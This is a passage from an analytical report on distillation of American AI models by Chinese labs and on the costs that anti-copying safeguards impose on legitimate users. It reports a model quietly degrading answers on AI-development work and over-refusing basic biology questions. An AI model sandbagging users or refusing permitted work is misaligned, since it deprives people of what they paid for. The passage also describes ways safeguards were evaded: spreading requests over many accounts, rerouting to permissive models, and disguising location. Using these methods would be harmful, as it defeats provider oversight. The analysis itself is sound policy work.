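The data-centre rule probably explains little of GLM-5.5's delay up to late November. Zhipu had meant to release the model in November, so most of the work should have been finished before the rule took effect, and data centres that already served Chinese companies still had almost three months to get a licence. Some may have reacted early, since Asian data centres were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand, according to another headline in The Business Times. But Reuters' source described the rule as a threat to Zhipu's new end-of-year target, not as the reason it missed the November one.

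Anthropic's safeguards fit the dates better, since they had been in place for up to twelve weeks, but an ordinary engineering delay would fit just as well. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4. If the number of parameters active for each token rose in proportion and the amount of training text stayed the same, training would take four times the computation. A project like that can easily run a month late for engineering reasons alone.

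Moonshot wasn't late in November. Kimi K3 was out by July, so a six-month interval would put Kimi K4 in about January 2027. Constantin forecasts that K4 would come out in mid-2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and in late November the company was still trying to rent more.

### How far the anonymous sources carry the claim

Two people told Reuters that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late, but only one of them blamed the safeguards. The same person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. One person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work. None of these sources said how long a delay the safeguards had caused. Zhipu and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the many other articles about the delays mostly repeat the Reuters report.

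Insiders at a laboratory that is behind schedule have a reason to blame Washington or Anthropic rather than their own laboratory. But it is awkward for these companies to admit that the safeguards hurt them, because this implies that they depended on copying that American providers forbid, at a time when Beijing was calling the allegations groundless. The claim that safeguards caused some delay is therefore fairly credible, but the evidence doesn't show that the delay was large.

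There is also evidence that the laboratories had found other models whose answers they could train on. DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train the models they released in October, according to people with direct knowledge cited by The Information (relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*, 2026). Constantin reports that as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's, whose latest releases it found to be attractive substitutes.

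If both reports are right, Moonshot released a major update while Anthropic's defences were in force and changed teachers when OpenAI's defences improved. Its loss would then be the difference in quality between the teachers, plus the work of switching, which can be considerable. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes on his site Interconnects that answers from a new teacher sometimes make a student worse for no obvious reason, and that finding out which answers help takes research.

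### What GLM-5.4 suggests

Three days before Reuters' report, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the missing flagship would matter much less, because Zhipu would already have a model of about the same quality that is probably cheaper to run. But Zhipu made this claim about its own product in the week it missed a deadline, so it may be overstated.

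The GLM-5.4 release shows that Zhipu could still ship an improved model in November. This fits with size being the main difficulty with GLM-5.5, because GLM-5.4 did not need a new 3-trillion-parameter base model. It counts somewhat against a shortage of distilled data being the main problem, since a smaller flagship also needs good examples.

However, Zhipu could have trained GLM-5.4 on answers it saved from its campaign in June and July. Saved answers delay the effect of any API restriction, but they lose value as the leading models improve. A laboratory that lost access in September might therefore be slowed more in 2027 than it was in November.

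### The case that distillation closed the gap

The dispute about these delays is part of a larger one about why Chinese models are so close to American ones when Chinese developers have far fewer advanced chips. In their joint advisory, the FBI, NSA and CISA call distillation the "critical core" of how the accused companies develop models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, AsiaOne reports.

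Neither is backed by a measurement. The fullest argument is in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS argues that Chinese developers are capable and compete fiercely, so putting so much effort into copying would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not work. It adds that China has few firms that supply expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data from American models. It also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who thinks Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

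The companies' behaviour shows that they find distillation worthwhile, but it can't show that distillation is the main cause of their success, because the copying is so cheap. Alibaba's exchanges with Claude would cost $31 million at list price, and a company of its size would spend that much on a modest improvement.

CNAS also cites Lambert's estimate that the campaigns disclosed in February yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that, even divided among three companies, this exceeds DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". The research group Epoch AI estimated that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much, which is still plenty of data but a difference of one order of magnitude at most.

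Distillation also spares Chinese developers some of their own scarce computing, because the American company's chips generate the data, but the direct saving is small. Suppose the 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report averaged 5,000 output tokens, and the teacher model used 200 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. Generating all the answers would take 3.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half a percent of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Long prompts and inefficient use of the chips might raise this tenfold, to about 4 percent.

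The larger saving comes from not having to repeat the training and failed experiments that made the teacher model good enough to write those answers. The copiers could not have produced the same data by generating the same number of tokens with a weaker model of their own. The strong view remains plausible, though no one has measured the effect, because the copiers get the results of work that they might not have had the chips to do.

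### The case that it was one factor among several

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They may well have wanted to credit the engineers, and the US official had a policy to justify.

Lambert gives technical reasons for a similar view. Laboratories now improve their best models largely through reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating attempts by the model being trained. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts, so a laboratory short of chips stays short however many answers it collects. Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese laboratories' results in the later stages of training, and thinks limits on chip sales would have far more impact than attempts to stop distillation.

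This is the best sceptical argument because it depends on how training works rather than on anyone's claims. Distillation still has some important uses in reinforcement learning, since a teacher model's solutions give the student a better start and the teacher can write the tasks and grade the attempts.

Lambert's assessment of the numbers holds up less well. In February he judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, but Anthropic later counted 12.1 million in two weeks of July. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that is 120 to 300 billion tokens. He had described a 20-billion-token fine-tuning dataset for his own team's Olmo 3 model and thought ten times as much would be reasonable, which is about what DeepSeek would have collected from Claude alone in those two weeks.

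The same update weakens an argument the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj made in July. He noted that DeepSeek had used Claude far less than Moonshot or MiniMax had, yet made some of China's most powerful models, so distillation might contribute only marginally. But Anthropic counted only the Claude traffic it had detected, and US agencies allege that DeepSeek also distilled several other companies' models. His more general claim, that nobody knows how much distillation contributes, still holds.

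Part of the disagreement has no exact answer because the effects of training data and engineering multiply. If good training data doubles what a laboratory gets out of its chips, and good engineering doubles it again, the result is four times as large. Losing either one would halve that result, so it makes no sense to call one of them the main cause. It would be more useful for a government to estimate how many months a developer would lose without answers from American models.

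### What Reuters found in 300 Chinese documents

Documents that Reuters reviewed show that distillation has become ordinary in China. Researchers use American models to answer questions and write code, companies build software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepare the material for training.

The Shanghai Jiao Tong University project shows how little data distillation can take. It turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples, using another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, for the translation. It then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on those examples.

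If each example had 5,000 tokens, the dataset had about 54 million. With the rule of thumb and chip speed assumed earlier, one pass through it would take 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 16 hours on one chip. Training a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 280,000 times as much computation. The researchers needed almost no computing of their own, but only because Alibaba had already trained the original model and published it.

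They could also reuse the examples without going back to OpenAI. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is what attracts developers short of computing power, because a Chinese team can get an American model's answer to a difficult question once and train on it repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

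The documents are better evidence of how widespread distillation is than of how much it helps the leading laboratories. Many of the projects produce small, specialised models. For example, in a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents, and trained a smaller model to do the planning. In January eight government agencies issued a policy package that encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but a cheaper inspection model for a factory does not narrow the gap at the frontier. The government documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

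### Whether chip and API controls reinforce each other

The earlier arithmetic supported only part of Anthropic's argument that chip controls also limit distillation. The controls limit how a laboratory can use the answers it has collected far more than they limit its ability to collect them.

Anthropic also said in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid progress, which critics take as a sign that the export controls have failed, depends in significant part on what they extracted from American models. Outsiders would find this hard to disprove, because fast progress could be attributed to distillation and slow progress to the controls.

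Chip controls also make copying more attractive. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing for developers who have money but can't buy enough chips, and thinks getting into a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Restricting chips alone is therefore likely to increase copying, which is a reason to restrict both chips and API access, though Anthropic gives a different one.

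Losing both American models and overseas chips could delay a laboratory by more or less than the sum of the two separate delays, depending on how it responds. Suppose a laboratory normally takes six months between models, that losing answers from American models would add two months, and that losing overseas chips would add six. If the delays simply add up, losing both means 14 months between models. But a laboratory waiting for chips could use the time to write its own training data, which might cut the interval to 12 months. Or it might need extra reinforcement learning to make up for the missing answers, which would take longer with fewer chips and could lengthen the interval to 18 months.

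The controls reinforce each other only in the 18-month case. The experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this could happen, though only for small models and maths problems. The November delays don't show which case is closest to the truth, because Reuters' sources gave a figure only for Moonshot's loss of overseas computing. Whichever case is closest, the chip controls probably slow developers more than restrictions on model access do, since a laboratory can replace one teacher model with another more easily than it can replace 8,000 chips.

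### Evidence that would separate the effects

The cleanest experiment would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can do this because outsiders lack access to the original model, the developer's own data and the distilled answers, and because full training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Researchers could run a smaller experiment by training one copy of a published base model on answers from American models and another on data made without them. They would then give both copies the same amount of reinforcement learning and compare the results. Repeating this with different amounts of computing power would show whether the answers become more or less valuable as chips get scarcer. Sokhansanj proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation study how much distillation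 adds to dangerous capabilities, and whether models that anyone can download would help as much.

The companies' own releases could also help show whether lost access slowed them. Anthropic's tests suggest that hidden reasoning matters a good deal for large programming tasks. If safeguards slowed Zhipu, its next models should fall behind mainly on such tasks. A chip shortage should instead lead to smaller models, longer gaps between releases and weaker performance on all kinds of tasks. CNAS warns that a developer's priorities can produce the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as distillation, so a change in that pattern after a developer loses access would be more informative than a single comparison.

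Comparing companies is harder because they rarely lose model access alone. In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5 while BIS was investigating whether firms such as Moonshot had obtained chips illegally (CTV News, *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*). Bloomberg later described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Laboratories also learn from each other's published models, so one that never used Claude can still benefit from what Moonshot collected.

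Even so, the licence deadline of 17 February offers a partial test. Moonshot depends on foreign data centres, while Zhipu has at least some Chinese chips of its own, and both face the same safeguards on American models. If Moonshot's releases slow sharply after February and Zhipu's do not, lost access to chips is a more likely cause than the safeguards. If Moonshot loses its overseas computing and Kimi K4 still appears in January or soon after, the forecast its sources gave Reuters was too pessimistic.

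## What the restrictions cost legitimate users and researchers

### False alarms when copying is rare

When extraction attempts are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate detector blocks can be legitimate. Suppose customers send 10 million requests, of which 1,000 try to extract the model's reasoning. A detector catches 90 percent of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other requests. Anthropic gives 0.1 percent as the upper limit on wrongly flagged requests for its extraction classifier, and the other figures are assumptions. The detector blocks 900 real attempts and 9,999 legitimate requests, so only about 8 percent of its blocks are correct.

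A provider needs better evidence to close an account than to block a request, because a mistaken closure can stop a business, while a mistaken block is usually a small nuisance. It can get some of that evidence by counting flags per account. Suppose the 10 million requests came from 100,000 accounts that sent 100 each, and a copier used ten of those accounts to make all 1,000 attempts.

| What the provider acts on | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
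|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 900 requests | 9,999 requests | 8% |
| Accounts with three or more flags, if errors are random | 10 accounts | About 15 accounts | 40% |
| Accounts with five or more flags, if errors are random | 10 accounts | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| Accounts with five or more flags, if errors fall on 1,000 customers, ten each | 10 accounts | 1,000 accounts | 1% |

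Counting flags works very well if false alarms are random, but they probably aren't. A customer whose normal work looks like extraction will keep collecting flags. In this example the provider could wait for 50 flags before acting, since each of the copier's accounts would get about 90. But if the copier spread its attempts over 1,000 accounts, none would get more than one.

Human reviewers can check whether a flagged customer has an innocent explanation. If each account takes half an hour, one person would need a day and a half to review 25 accounts and about three months to review 1,010. Review is more useful for bans than for blocks, because a customer whose request is blocked needs the answer immediately. It also helps less when the provider has agreed not to store a customer's requests.

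### Evaluators and small firms

Some customers' normal work looks like copying. Teams that test models, for example, automatically send many similar questions and save the answers. In Khilar's development weeks, legitimate teams running a school maths benchmark from three or ten accounts set off the first detector 79 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as copiers did. In the later, untouched weeks, the improved version flagged every ten-account team but only 34 percent of three-account teams. Testing teams may therefore be flagged less often if they use fewer accounts, but strict per-account rate limits would push them to use more.

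A small company that tests its own product can look as if it is distilling a model. On 24 November 2026, someone asked on the forum Hacker News how a company can prove that it isn't distilling Claude. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, the poster said Anthropic had accused the company of distillation and given it 24 hours to disprove the accusation. The poster said the company trained no models but ran automatic benchmarks every time it changed its AI settings.

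Nobody has confirmed this account. The poster was anonymous, did not publish Anthropic's message and did not return to the discussion, and Anthropic had made no public comment two days later. Several people suggested that a thief was using the company's API key. That is plausible, because Anthropic says stolen keys most often come from customers who accidentally exposed them, for example in published code. Anthropic's terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, so a company could be accused of copying done by a thief.

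To clear itself, the company would need records of which program sent each request and why. Cornelißen recommends separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, so that the customer can trace unusual traffic and switch off one key without stopping its product. But a three-person firm is less likely to have such records ready within 24 hours than a large company with a security team.

Another user in the same discussion complained that Anthropic's system had flagged an AI agent for "reasoning extraction" while the agent was working on tax forms. These users' accounts, like that of the developer whose Taiwanese ID failed OpenAI's check, show how a restriction can go wrong but not how often it does. People whose checks went smoothly have little reason to post about it, and someone trying to copy a model could easily invent a complaint.

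### Developers who had to change their software

Anthropic's protection for Claude's reasoning also affects legitimate customers. It rejects requests if the customer's software has altered earlier parts of the conversation, which many ordinary programs do. Anthropic thinks the most common reason is compaction, in which software replaces old messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long. Programs that insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a conversation may also need rewriting.

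Developers who aren't ready can let the API drop Claude's earlier reasoning instead. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, warning that it can significantly increase output tokens. If the increase were 30 percent, a company that spends $10,000 a month on output would pay another $3,000. Anthropic offers compaction and tool-changing features as replacements, though both were still in beta. It also says that leaving conversations unaltered lets the API reuse stored prompts, which makes replies faster and cheaper. Some customers may therefore save money once they have adapted.

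The restrictions burdened new companies first. Older accounts are exempt on models such as Opus 5.5, so a start-up has to adapt while an established competitor can keep its old software. Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts, but honest start-ups use new accounts too.

Customers also pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges this cost to legitimate users. The charge is small. At the price used earlier, $8 per million input tokens, a request with 100,000 tokens of background material would cost 80 cents if Anthropic billed only for the input. A block that stops an agent halfway through several hours of work could easily cost the customer more.

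### Hidden downgrades and independent testing

Unlike an error message, one restriction in Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, was invisible to customers. Fortune (2026) reported that the model would give worse answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure used to train large models. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing.

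Researchers objected within hours. The research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web (2026). Will Brown, research lead at the AI company Prime Intellect, said it felt as though Anthropic didn't trust anybody else to do AI research. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that users also worried they had spent money on a model that wasn't doing what they expected. Anthropic apologised within days and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

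This is the best available evidence of how legitimate users might react to the altered responses that American security agencies recommended in September. Altered responses work against copiers only if they are secret, but secrecy also prevents legitimate customers from noticing and complaining when they are mistaken for copiers.

Hidden changes can spoil safety tests too. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of a set of tasks, and its provider silently sends half of them to a weaker model that solves 60 percent. An outside evaluator would record 70 percent, which is wrong for both models. If the tasks measured a dangerous ability, the evaluator would underestimate the stronger model. The agencies want providers to warn safety researchers and outside evaluators, but a provider can warn only those it knows about. Khilar, for example, works independently and might be unknown to providers.

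Safety researchers may also need to see a model's reasoning, for example to check whether it matches the answer. Providers that hide the reasoning make this research harder, and the extraction classifier blocks requests for the model to reveal it, including those from researchers.

### Scientists in regions Anthropic does not serve

Anthropic's regional ban excludes scientists regardless of what they study. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had "notable dual-use potential", meaning the same knowledge could be used for good or harm. The company does not say how many were in each group.

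The case for exclusion rests on the more worrying projects. In May, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering the chikungunya virus, including its ability to spread and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In another case, a researcher who was redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to describe the work vaguely in progress reports.

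Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and the argument for excluding them does not depend on their intentions. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of people, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist can therefore describe a project honestly without knowing what the institution will do with the results.

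The argument against exclusion is that much of this research is useful, even when it carries risks. Studying how bird flu adapts to mammals could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early. One of the researchers Anthropic banned was studying animal venoms to find new painkillers and antidepressants. Work like this may benefit patients everywhere. The ban also covers scientists whose research has no obvious military use.

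Exclusion has not reliably kept risky projects out either. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application rewrote its software to send biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Before releasing a new version, it tested that questions Claude would normally refuse did not reach Claude. Because of Anthropic's restrictions, some of the most sensitive requests went to providers more likely to answer them.

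*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that this is likely whenever a government or company restricts access without offering a supervised alternative. The paper is mainly about models that anyone can download, and part of its evidence is a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Ignoring a company rule is much easier than disguising one's location, so the survey is weak evidence of how many scientists would turn to resellers. The chikungunya case is better evidence, though it is only one case.

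Safeguards on the content of answers sometimes worked better than the regional ban. One bird flu researcher got past the ban with an American server and a private email service, then exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. But the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. In another case, a reseller's customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application with Opus 5 on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The safeguards allowed this because the application focused on making a virus weaker.

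Anthropic argues that seeing such projects early can help governments respond, but it saw these ones only because the scientists got around its ban. This tension strengthens the case for giving civilian laboratories supervised access, though it doesn't justify helping a military laboratory alter viruses.

### What resellers and relays do with private data

Scientists who turn to a reseller take on other risks. The reseller may swap in a weaker model, which could invalidate their results without their noticing. It may also save their unpublished ideas, patient data or grant applications and sell them. Anthropic says proxy services often keep users' exchanges without their knowledge or consent. A customer who finds out has little recourse, because many sellers are anonymous.

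People who never tried to evade a restriction can also have their data exposed. Anthropic says DeepSeek selected some of the people using its models through popular coding tools and secretly sent their requests to Claude. One of these users worked with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, and their requests included working passwords for a government database. Another, at a Chinese technology company, exposed the full specifications and strategic goals of a major AI programme.

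Xiaomi's campaign exposed names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. Many had used routing services that are common in the United States and Europe, though Anthropic found no sign that Americans' data was exposed. Xiaomi had offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, and most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial partly to collect conversations it could replay through Claude.

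The restrictions cause only part of this harm. A regional ban pushes people towards resellers that may sell their data. But Xiaomi's users had chosen a Chinese model that was openly available to them, and Xiaomi could have misused their conversations even if Anthropic had served China.

Efforts to catch copiers can also reduce privacy. Anthropic could describe these users' projects only because it had examined their requests, although they had never chosen to deal with the company. Anthropic now argues that offering advanced biology help safely requires retaining at least some data. A drug company that wants to keep its research confidential might then have to choose between privacy and the best model.

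### What providers give up

Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens from distillers. At the Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, that could be anything from $16 million, for two trillion input tokens, to $360 million, for nine trillion output tokens. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic avoids the cost of generating those replies and can use the chips to serve other customers.

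Losing legitimate customers could cost providers more in the long run. Many replies to the Hacker News post advised the company to change providers. Cornelißen thinks switching would not solve the problem, since OpenAI's terms are similar, but advises developers who depend entirely on one provider to test an alternative before they need it. A developer who has had one bad experience may move some of its work to a second provider. The first provider then loses some revenue even if it never bans the developer.

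### Trusted access, appeals and research exemptions

Silicon Canals reported that when Fable 5 came out, its biology safeguards were so sensitive that it could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to a weaker model. Anthropic said it was working to reduce such errors, and that approved biologists could use the less restricted Mythos 5 through a separate trusted-access programme. These programmes give approved users abilities that a provider withholds from others.

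Anthropic argues that advanced biology needs such programmes because a classifier can't reliably detect what an expert intends to do with an answer. The toxin and smallpox-family cases support this, since the requests looked like legitimate medical research and may well have been. Checking the user's institution adds information that the request doesn't contain, but it favours people at well-known universities and companies over students, independent researchers and new firms. It is also a poor remedy for false alarms on basic questions, such as what a prion is, because people shouldn't need a provider's approval to ask them.

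A similar programme could protect people who test models. An evaluator could register its accounts and name the benchmark it planned to run, and the provider could exempt those questions from its copying detector. Copiers would probably apply too, but a standard benchmark has a fixed list of questions, so they could collect only a limited set of answers. The programme would work less well for safety researchers who invent new questions as they go.

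Appeals are useful only if customers know what they are accused of and have time to respond. The company on Hacker News apparently knew the accusation but had one day to answer it. Researchers affected by a hidden downgrade would not know they had anything to appeal.

Giving everybody more time to appeal would also help copiers. Suppose a provider limited suspicious accounts to 100 requests a day during a five-day appeal instead of closing them. A wrongly accused company could keep a small service running, but a campaign with 3,500 accounts could appeal for all of them and collect another 1.75 million replies. A provider could reduce this risk by offering the longer appeal only to established customers with a verified identity, though new firms would again be worse off.

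Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to train models on Claude's output without prior permission. A university group studying distillation can already ask for an exemption, but it is unclear how often Anthropic grants one. Neither policy nor contract prohibits a company from testing whether its own product still works. The firm on Hacker News therefore would not have needed an exemption for its benchmarks, but it did need a way to prove that it was running nothing else.

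Supervised access for scientists in unserved regions would require an exception to the regional ban. Gomes suggests subsidised access to monitored cloud services, but expects some users would still try to avoid oversight. A provider could try this with a few named civilian laboratories, storing their requests and blocking the most dangerous subjects. It would first have to establish who controlled each laboratory and where the experiments would take place, because people can look like civilians when the institute is military, as in the chikungunya application.
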